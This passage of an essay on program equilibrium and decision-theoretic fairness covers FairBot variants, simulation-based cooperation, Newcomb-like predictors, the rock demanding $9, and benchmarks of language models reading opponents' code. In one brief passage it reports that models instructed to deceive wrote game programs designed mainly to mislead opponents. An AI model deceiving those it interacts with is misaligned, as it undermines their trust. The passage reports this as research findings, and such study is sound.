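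| Bounded PrudentBot against | If the proof fits within k | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | D, C | D, C |
| **FairBotₖ** | C, C | D, D |
| **itself** | C, C | D, D |

Nobody knows which column is right, and therefore whether PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with itself when all the searches have the same limit. If the proof fits, then PA can prove in about n symbols that no proof of n symbols or fewer ends in a contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that any proof of this statement needs at least n^δ symbols for some δ > 0, but whether about n symbols are enough is still open.

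Another program in their library, CupodTrollBot, cooperates with everyone except one particular program. It searches for a proof that its opponent's text is exactly that program's text, and cooperates if it finds none. Against FairBotₖ the search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. Whether FairBotₖ can prove within its limit that CupodTrollBot cooperates, and so cooperate too, depends on the same open question.

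Suppose we rewrote CupodTrollBot to compare the two texts directly. Its moves would stay the same, but there would be a short proof that it cooperates with FairBotₖ, since it is easy to prove that two given texts differ. So FairBotₖ would cooperate with the rewritten program for large enough k, while its move against the original is unknown.

### A FairBot that runs its opponent

Caspar Oesterheld's *ε-grounded FairBot* (2019) simulates its opponent instead of using proofs. With a small probability ε, it cooperates outright. Otherwise it runs the opponent's code, with its own code as the input, and copies the result. Levine's example of programs that usually run each other follows this design.

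As in Levine's example, two copies cooperate with certainty. Each chain of simulations ends when some program cooperates outright, and every program above it then makes the same move. On average a chain involves 1/ε programs, or 20 if ε is 5%.

Against other opponents, let q be the probability that the opponent cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot. Then ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability

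c = ε + (1 − ε)q.

In our table, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2. The opponent's average score is therefore 1 + 2c − q, or

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

If ε is below 1/2, the opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns it 2 points. Two copies of the program then form a program equilibrium. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* allows ε up to 2/3 because it uses a table with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. DefectBot gets 1 + 2ε against the program, slightly more than it would get from mutual defection. The program is therefore exploitable, unlike FairBot, but only with probability ε.

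The opponent's code affects c only through q. CooperateBot, its padded variants and every X_S with a provable S have q = 1, so ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with all of them, even if X_S takes a very long time to find its proof. FairBot itself needs no proof because it responds to what its opponent's code returns. Of the four ways to count opponents as the same, it respects the coarsest, which groups opponents that take the same action in this match. This holds if we compare probabilities instead of single moves.

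The argument about N and Z does not apply here, because ε-grounded FairBot uses random numbers and does not halt on all code. If its opponent runs forever, it usually does too. Random choice also resolves the conflict with an opponent that runs it and does the opposite. For deterministic programs, the equations in this match had no solution. Now q = 1 − c, and therefore

c = 1/(2 − ε).

With ε = 5%, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates about 51% of the time and its opponent about 49%.

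Cooper and colleagues consider running an opponent more practical than reasoning about it, since a large neural network is easy to run but it may be impossible to prove anything about its output. However, a program that runs its opponent has to wait for it, so a slow opponent is a problem even if its behavior is easy to prove.

### Cooperation between different designs

The four programs in the *Note on the Compatibility* include ε-grounded FairBot and the unbounded FairBot. Let E be the sentence that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates in the match between them, and F the sentence that FairBot cooperates.

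1. PA ⊢ □E → F, by FairBot's definition.
2. PA ⊢ F → E. If FairBot cooperates, ε-grounded FairBot does too, whether it acts outright or copies.
3. PA ⊢ □E → E, so PA ⊢ E by Löb's theorem, and FairBot cooperates as well.

PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε and so fails the original DefectBot test. The note therefore has PrudentBot search for a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε.

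CliqueBot and each of the four defect against each other. The note ignores limits on proof length, so its results for PrudentBot do not determine the outcomes of the matches with equal limits described above.

### What programs can achieve by running each other

Programs that compare text can support any outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. Cooper and colleagues ask how many of these outcomes remain possible if programs may only run each other. They call a program *simulationist* if it uses the other programs' code only by running it, with inputs that are the submitted programs or other simulationist programs.

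Oesterheld's design has trouble with three players because each program would have to run two others. Each simulation then starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so if ε is below 1/2, the number of simulations tends to grow without end.

Cooper and colleagues avoid this by having each program decide in advance how deep its simulations will go. The programs read the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, and T is how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If T is 0, a program acts without simulating. Otherwise it runs all the programs on shortened copies of the sequence, which gives them smaller values of T, and treats the results as the earlier rounds of a repeated game. Its own move can then reward or punish the others for what they did in those rounds.

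If the players share a random sequence, this method can support any average payoffs they could reach together, as long as each player gets strictly more than the minimum the others could hold them to. The results stay the same if one program is replaced by another that makes the same moves on the same inputs.

If each program has only its own random numbers, some of these outcomes can no longer be achieved. In one example, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone gets 14. The other two can punish the defector only if both hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9.

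Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same throughout her simulations. Each of the others independently detects this with probability at most 3/4, so they both hire a lawyer at most 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 then gets 10.75 on average, or about 10.66 if the others respond by defecting instead. Either way she does better than by cooperating.

Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulationist programs can keep all three pirates cooperating in equilibrium without shared randomness, if we exclude programs that punish others by refusing to halt. CliqueBots could, because each pirate would immediately see if another's program was different. So in some games, programs that respond only to behavior cannot achieve everything that programs that read code can.

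The Prisoner's Dilemma in our table does not have this difficulty, because each player's score is the sum of one amount that depends only on their own move and another that depends only on their opponent's. For such games, Cooper and colleagues show that nearly all of Tennenholtz's theorem holds even without shared randomness.

### Language models as readers of code

Language models can read an opponent's code without proving anything about it or running it. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, call them "approximate interpreters". They want an agent to respond to the function a program computes rather than to the program's text. They note that formal verification is undecidable in general and that trivial changes of wording can break it. In their method, a language model repeatedly rewrites its own program to do well against the opponent's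 code, using scores and the results of test runs as feedback.

The SPARC benchmark gives some evidence of how much a model's reading of code depends on wording. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) collected 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, written in Python. Models had to predict from the code whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers also made two versions that changed the code's text without changing what the programs do. In the "masked" version, they removed the comments and replaced the names of the strategies. In the "obfuscated" version, they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

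| Model | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| **Qwen 2.5 Coder, reasoning step by step** | 83.0% | 80.1% | 75.9% |
| **Qwen 2.5 Coder, answering directly** | 68.5% | 66.4% | 49.8% |

The two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were almost as accurate without meaningful names, while Qwen 2.5 Coder lost nearly 19 points when it answered directly. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Even a model that is equally accurate on both versions could misjudge different programs in each, so an opponent that relied on it might still treat two wordings of the same strategy differently.

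Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other over ten rounds. Each copy could see the opponent's previous program before writing its next one. Each program also received the opponent's current code as input, and the researchers traced how much it used that code. Programs used it most in the first round. Use then fell sharply as they came to rely on the opponent's earlier moves in the game.

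The models still responded to each other's code between rounds. From the second round on, only 9.9% of cases showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program, according to a judge model. So even when a program ignores its opponent's wording, the model that writes the next version may respond to it. Some models had instructions to deceive where useful, including through how their code looked. Only these models often wrote programs meant mainly to mislead, but they did not score much better than their opponents.

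Duclaux and colleagues directly compared information about behavior with information about text, using eight fixed programs instead of language models. Each program receives only a signal about which of the eight it is facing. One kind of signal groups programs by how often their moves differ, and the other by how similar their code is. A program cooperates if, given the signal, it is likely enough to be facing an opponent it would cooperate with.

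When that probability has to be at least 50%, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium once a signal about behavior removes 14% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, or a signal about text removes 7%. If programs require certainty, both kinds of signal have to identify the opponent completely. But no two of the eight programs behave alike, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of rewriting a program without changing its behavior.

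## Disputes over what a fair opponent may react to

A bounded FairBot fails both formal definitions of a fair opponent, although it isn't designed to punish agents for how they name their variables. We can judge whether the definitions are too strict by comparing them with the informal standards that decision theorists had in mind.

### What the informal standards allow

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a class of problems fair if an agent's payoff depends only on its choices and policies, not directly on its algorithm. For example, it is fair to offer $10 for choosing X and nothing for choosing Y, but unfair to pay the $10 only if the agent chose X because of its place in the alphabet.

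*Functional Decision Theory* uses a narrower standard, under which the outcome must depend only on what the agent does in the dilemma it is facing. It gives two examples of mind readers who break this rule. The first pays $1 million to agents who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The second pays $1 million to followers of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news. Fallenstein's definition excludes both. The 2014 definition excludes only the second, because a behavioral agent may reward what others do in Newcomb's problem, just as TrollBot rewards what they do to DefectBot.

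Defenders of causal decision theory have argued that Newcomb's problem is unfair because it punishes rational agents. *Functional Decision Theory* replies that Omega punishes you for taking both boxes and does not care how or why you take one, "so long as you one-box predictably". This condition matters because some ways of choosing are harder to predict than others.

A looser standard lets the payoff depend on your action and on a prediction of it. Taken literally, this excludes very little. Omega could predict that every program with a variable named x will take both boxes. The payoff would still depend only on the choice and the prediction, but renaming the variable could gain a program $1 million. So a standard that allows predictions also has to limit how the predictor may reach them.

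### Payoffs that depend on a policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the idea that payoffs may depend on a policy. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, usually assumes that a reward depends only on the current state and action. In a *Newcomblike decision process*, the reward and the next state may also depend on the agent's policy, which is the probability that it takes each action in each state.

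One example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, without other drivers being able to tell which it chose. The careful days go better, because fewer accidents make up for slower trips. But if the maker then sells cars that are always careful, other drivers will learn this and cut them off. How well careful driving works on a given day depends on how the car usually drives.

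In their version of Newcomb's problem, box A is worth 5 and a full box B is worth 10. Let p be the probability that the agent takes only box B, and suppose that Omega fills box B with probability p. Taking only box B then earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 5 + 10p. Whatever p is, taking both boxes earns 5 more. But the average reward of the whole policy is

p × 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p,

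which is highest when p = 1.

Many learning programs estimate the value of each action separately, and such a program will detect the extra 5 from taking both boxes. Bell and colleagues prove that if the program keeps trying both actions and settles on a policy, it will settle on taking both boxes. It then earns 5 instead of 10, although the reward depends only on its policy.

Two agents with the same policy get the same average reward in any such process, even if their code differs. Bell and colleagues mostly assume that rewards change smoothly with the policy. They point out that an environment with access to an agent's code may be unable to calculate the agent's exact action probabilities, but can always estimate them by sampling the agent's actions.

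A policy specifies what an agent does in every state, so the environment may punish the agent in one state for what it would do in another. TrollBot's rule is therefore allowed if we treat the matches with TrollBot and DefectBot as two states of one process. *Functional Decision Theory* would count them as two separate dilemmas and so call TrollBot unfair.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) uses a *dependence function* to describe a similar class of problems. This function takes the agent's policy and returns the policies of other parts of the environment. In Newcomb's problem, Omega's prediction is the only such part, and the function returns the agent's own policy. The setting does not distinguish an exact copy of the agent from another program that acts the same way.

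### A predictor that the agent can simulate

In 2010, Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem that became known as Agent Simulates Predictor. Omega cannot simulate the agent, so it predicts the agent's choice from a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions. The agent, which runs UDT, has enough computing power to simulate Omega. It can therefore work out what is in box B. The contents then seem settled, so taking both boxes appears to add $1,000. But Omega can predict this reasoning without a simulation, so it leaves box B empty. The agent gets $1,000, while a simple program that always takes only box B gets $1 million.

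*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a formal model of this problem, which it credits to Vladimir Slepnev. Omega searches all proofs of up to N symbols in ZFC. The agent searches PA, but without a limit on length. It looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then for proofs of $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0, and takes the first action for which it finds one. So the agent has more time, and Omega has stronger axioms. For large N, the argument goes as follows:

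1. Omega's search is finite, so PA can prove its result by writing out the computation. ZFC proves that PA is sound. ZFC therefore has a short proof that Omega fills box B if and only if PA proves that it does.
2. Suppose Omega fills the box. Then PA proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, and does not prove this of taking only box B. The agent takes both.
3. Suppose Omega leaves the box empty. Then PA proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,000, and does not prove that any action leads to more. The agent takes both.
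4. ZFC can carry out lines 1 to 3 in a short proof. Omega finds this proof and leaves the box empty.

If the two exchange proof systems, so that the agent searches ZFC proofs of up to N symbols and Omega searches all of PA, the agent gets $1 million. The agent's search is finite, so PA proves that the agent takes only box B if and only if it does, and ZFC can prove this equivalence. Omega fills the box if and only if PA has such a proof, so ZFC proves that taking only box B leads to $1 million. Unless ZFC is inconsistent, it has no proof of a better outcome, so the agent takes only box B.

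One commenter on the post suggests that the failing agent may be right to take both boxes, since it does not know that Omega's proof system is consistent. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent can prove that taking only box B leads to $0 but cannot prove that it leads to $1 million.

In the failing case, Omega is a bounded FairBot for which filling box B corresponds to cooperating, so it is unfair by both formal definitions. It fills the box for a program that immediately takes only box B, but not for one that takes only box B after a calculation too long for Omega's proofs to cover. The two programs have the same policy, so neither a dependence function nor a Newcomblike decision process can describe this Omega.

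The formal definitions give different results for the Omega described earlier, which has weak axioms but unlimited time and fills box B if PA proves that the agent will take only that box. This Omega fails Fallenstein's test but passes the 2014 test because the substitution lemma implies that it treats provably equivalent agents alike.

Modal UDT does very badly against this predictor. The next table gives its result when it searches for proofs in PA and first considers taking only box B. The result is calculated from the definitions and does not come from the works named here.

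| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDT takes | only B | both | both | only B | only B |
| Box B | full | full | empty | empty | empty |
| UDT gets | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |

The values stay the same from level 3 on. UDT takes only box B, finds it empty and gets nothing. The same happens if it considers two-boxing first. A program that always takes only box B gets $1 million for the same action. The problem is unfair by Fallenstein's definition but fair by the 2014 definition.

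### The rock that demands $9

Bargaining can also favor the simpler player. Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game* describes the standard experiment, in which a Proposer offers to split $10 with a Responder. If the Responder refuses the split, both get nothing.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discusses a version in which both players move at the same time. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. A human plays against a UDT agent that can simulate the human completely. The human has heard that UDT is a powerful predictor, so they write 9, expecting UDT to predict this and write 1. UDT does so and gets only $1, even though it is the better predictor. Soares and Fallenstein credit Slepnev with this game, but Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, believes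 he invented it.

*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* replaces the human with a rock with "$9" painted on it. The rock's opponent follows logical decision theory (LDT), a family of theories that includes TDT, UDT and FDT. The LDT agent asks for $1, since it would otherwise get nothing, so the rock gets $9. An LDT agent gets at most $5 on average against another LDT agent, because the two are alike and share at most $10.

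According to the post, an LDT agent that yields to the rock will refuse if you demand $9 because the rock did so well, or if you build a robot that always demands $9. One commenter calls this agent an unfair opponent because it gives in to $9 "from rocks but not from us", and argues that the payoff then depends directly on the algorithm.

Whether this is true depends on how the opponent tells a rock from a reasoner. Always demanding $9 is a pattern of behavior, and an opponent can test for it without looking at how a program is written. To see this, let H be a player that follows this rule, which is again an example constructed from the definitions:

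- Demand $1 if PA proves that the other player demands $9 from H and also demands $9 from the rock.
- Otherwise demand $5.

A reasoner that demands $9 from H will usually demand only $1 from the rock, because $1 is better than nothing.

| Player | Demand from H | Demand from the rock | H demands | Player gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | $9 | $9 | $1 | $9 |
| **Robot that always demands $9** | $9 | $9 | $1 | $9 |
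| **Reasoner** | $9 | $1 | $5 | $0 |

H gives in to the rock but not to the reasoner, as in the commenter's complaint. The proof that modal agents are behavioral extends to games with more than two actions, so H is fair by the 2014 definition. H is unfair by Fallenstein's definition, because the rock and the reasoner make the same demand of H but get different amounts.

H's motive is also sensible. A player that lowers its demand against the rock shows that it responds to incentives, so refusing its demand might teach it to ask for less. A rock can't learn, so refusing its demand would not have that effect. PrudentBot also uses a third party to find out whether an opponent's move depends on PrudentBot's own, but it exploits unresponsive opponents, whereas H gives in to them.

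The opponent in the post differs from H only in that it gives in to a natural rock but not to the robot, even though both make the same demand of everybody. PA can prove that their demands are the same, so an opponent that treats them differently is not behavioral. Under the 2014 definition, an opponent may therefore distinguish the rock from a reasoner, but not from a robot built to imitate the rock.

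Another comment suggests that the player is the robot's maker, not the robot. If someone paints "$9" on a rock and puts it in front of the LDT agent, the agent is playing against that person. On this view, refusing the robot is a response to its maker's behavior.

Yudkowsky's standard also leaves the matter open, because the verdict depends on what counts as a policy. Soares and Fallenstein define a policy as a map from what an agent observes to what it does. If the agent can observe whom it is playing, its policy includes what it demands from the rock. H's response then depends only on that policy, so H is fair. If a policy covers only the present match, H is unfair.

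An opponent can also discourage large demands while treating reasoners, robots and rocks alike. When it expects a demand of $9, it can ask for $1 with a probability slightly below 5/9, and otherwise ask for more. At 55%, the player demanding $9 averages $4.95, less than the $5 from an even split. But the rock cannot respond to this incentive, so the opponent averages only 55 cents against it, whereas a program that always asks for $1 gets $1.

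### Whether a standard of fairness is useful at all

Wei Dai objects to defining fair problems in a way that leaves out Agent Simulates Predictor. His argument has three steps:

1. Agent Simulates Predictor does not seem impossible to solve. Some decision theory may do well in it without doing worse elsewhere.
2. If so, a class of fair problems that excludes it only excuses existing theories from solving it.
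3. We should instead look for the theory that makes the best trade-offs over the problems that people or AI systems will actually face.

Critics of the argument doubt its first step, and suspect that a theory can do well in problems of this kind only by doing badly in others. Wei Dai replies that we could combine two theories into one that first works out which kind of problem it faces and then uses whichever of the two does better in it.

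That reply assumes that sorting problems into kinds adds no difficulty. In Agent Simulates Predictor, however, the predictor also has to predict the sorting. If the combined theory needs a long calculation to recognize the problem, the predictor may find no short proof that the agent will take only box B, and will then leave the box empty. A combined theory would therefore have to be easy to predict as well as correct. It is also a single decision theory, so it has its own evil problem in the modal setting.

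A separate issue with the third step is that real environments are sometimes unfair. Wei Dai regards a problem as fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and bargaining with somebody who can predict you is a real problem. One answer is that an unfair problem may be common and worth solving, but losing in it doesn't show that an agent chose badly. Some real cases also look less unfair if a fair problem's payoffs may depend on an agent's policy. For example, drivers who cut off careful cars respond to how those cars drive, not to their software.

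The main argument for having a standard of fairness is that every decision theory loses in some game. A commenter on *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* gives the simplest example, a game that pays $0 to anyone who has ever used LDT and $100 to everyone else. The post proves a stronger result for any agent, using only the game with the rock.

- If X always asks the rock for $1, then X loses out in the problem of playing against X. It gets at most $5 on average there, while the rock would get $9.
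- If X sometimes asks the rock for more, then it averages less than $1 against the rock. A program that always asks for $1 gets $1.

If every loss counted against a theory, no theory would be acceptable. Defenders of LDT therefore say that it is best in fair problems, and that playing against the LDT agent in the post is not a fair problem.

The post's author finds this answer suspicious. If playing against an LDT agent is an unfair problem, then LDT agents are unfair opponents, and it is odd to praise a theory for a contest that excludes its own followers. The author compares this to entering a hare in a race for tortoises. If we instead count an agent as acceptable only when playing against it is a fair problem, then the proof about X applies to every acceptable agent, so none of them is best in every fair problem.

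The complaint applies well to Fallenstein's definition. Modal UDT, with strong enough axioms, gets the best outcome in any provably extensional problem. But it is not an extensional opponent, because its move depends on whom it is playing. Under the 2014 definition, modal agents are fair opponents for each other, but no modal agent does best against all of them.

*Functional Decision Theory* considers another way to handle problems built against one theory. Suppose Fiona follows FDT, Carl follows causal decision theory, and a game punishes anyone who acts like a copy of Fiona. Fiona always loses this game, but Carl may win it. A fairer comparison would give Fiona that game and Carl one that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of Carl. The paper leaves open how to find such a counterpart for every problem in a principled way. For modal theories, the evil problems provide counterparts, but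 each theory gets the second-best outcome in its own evil problem, so the comparison always ends in a tie.

### Three uses of a standard

Much of the disagreement comes from using one standard for several purposes. Someone comparing decision theories wants to know whether an agent did worse because of its choices. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, describes the standard view that being irrational is sometimes better, which would mean that the richer agent need not have chosen better. *Newcomb University* describes a related reply, that causal decision theorists may have had only bad outcomes available, so choosing the least bad one does not count against them.

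Defenders of LDT say something similar about the rock. We can build an AI system that always demands $9, but an opponent that recognizes this will not give it $9. They argue that the rock's $9 was therefore never available to us, and that LDT does no worse than any agent we could have built instead. A causal decision theorist can defend taking both boxes in the same way, so anyone who accepts this defense for the rock needs a reason to reject it in Newcomb's problem. Fallenstein's condition avoids this dispute by making every outcome available to anyone who takes the right action.

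A definition used to prove a theorem only has to be exact and strong enough for the proof. Fallenstein's condition is exact and strong enough for the optimality theorem. It excludes FairBot, but that doesn't matter as long as nobody reads the theorem as a claim about matches with FairBot. Wei Dai accepts this use and agrees that such classes of opponents can help describe a theory's technical properties.

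Predicting real opponents is a different problem, because they react to whatever they can find out. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma with access to each other's source code. Analyzing code proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. A later tournament let programs safely run their opponents instead. By contrast, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found that language models write programs that parse an opponent's code and adapt to it.

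Duclaux and colleagues describe what a program can find out with a *transparency map*, which turns the opponent's program into a belief about which program it is. If the map returns the exact program, the players can read each other's code in full. If it always returns the same belief, they learn nothing and are back in the ordinary game. If it returns the same belief for two programs, no opponent can treat them differently. So we can sometimes tell from an opponent's sources of information whether it will respond only to behavior.

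An AI agent that can only send questions to another model cannot distinguish two models that give the same answers. An agent that knows only which company made the other model might cooperate with one model and defect against another that behaves identically, as CliqueBot does.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) measures how similar two language models are by how often they choose the same answers to questions about decision theory, such as whether to cooperate with an exact copy of yourself. Two models that answer at random would agree about 34% of the time. An opponent that uses this score responds to what a model says outside the game, not to how the model works. This opponent would be unfair under the definition in *Functional Decision Theory*, but the 2014 definition lets an opponent take behavior elsewhere into account.
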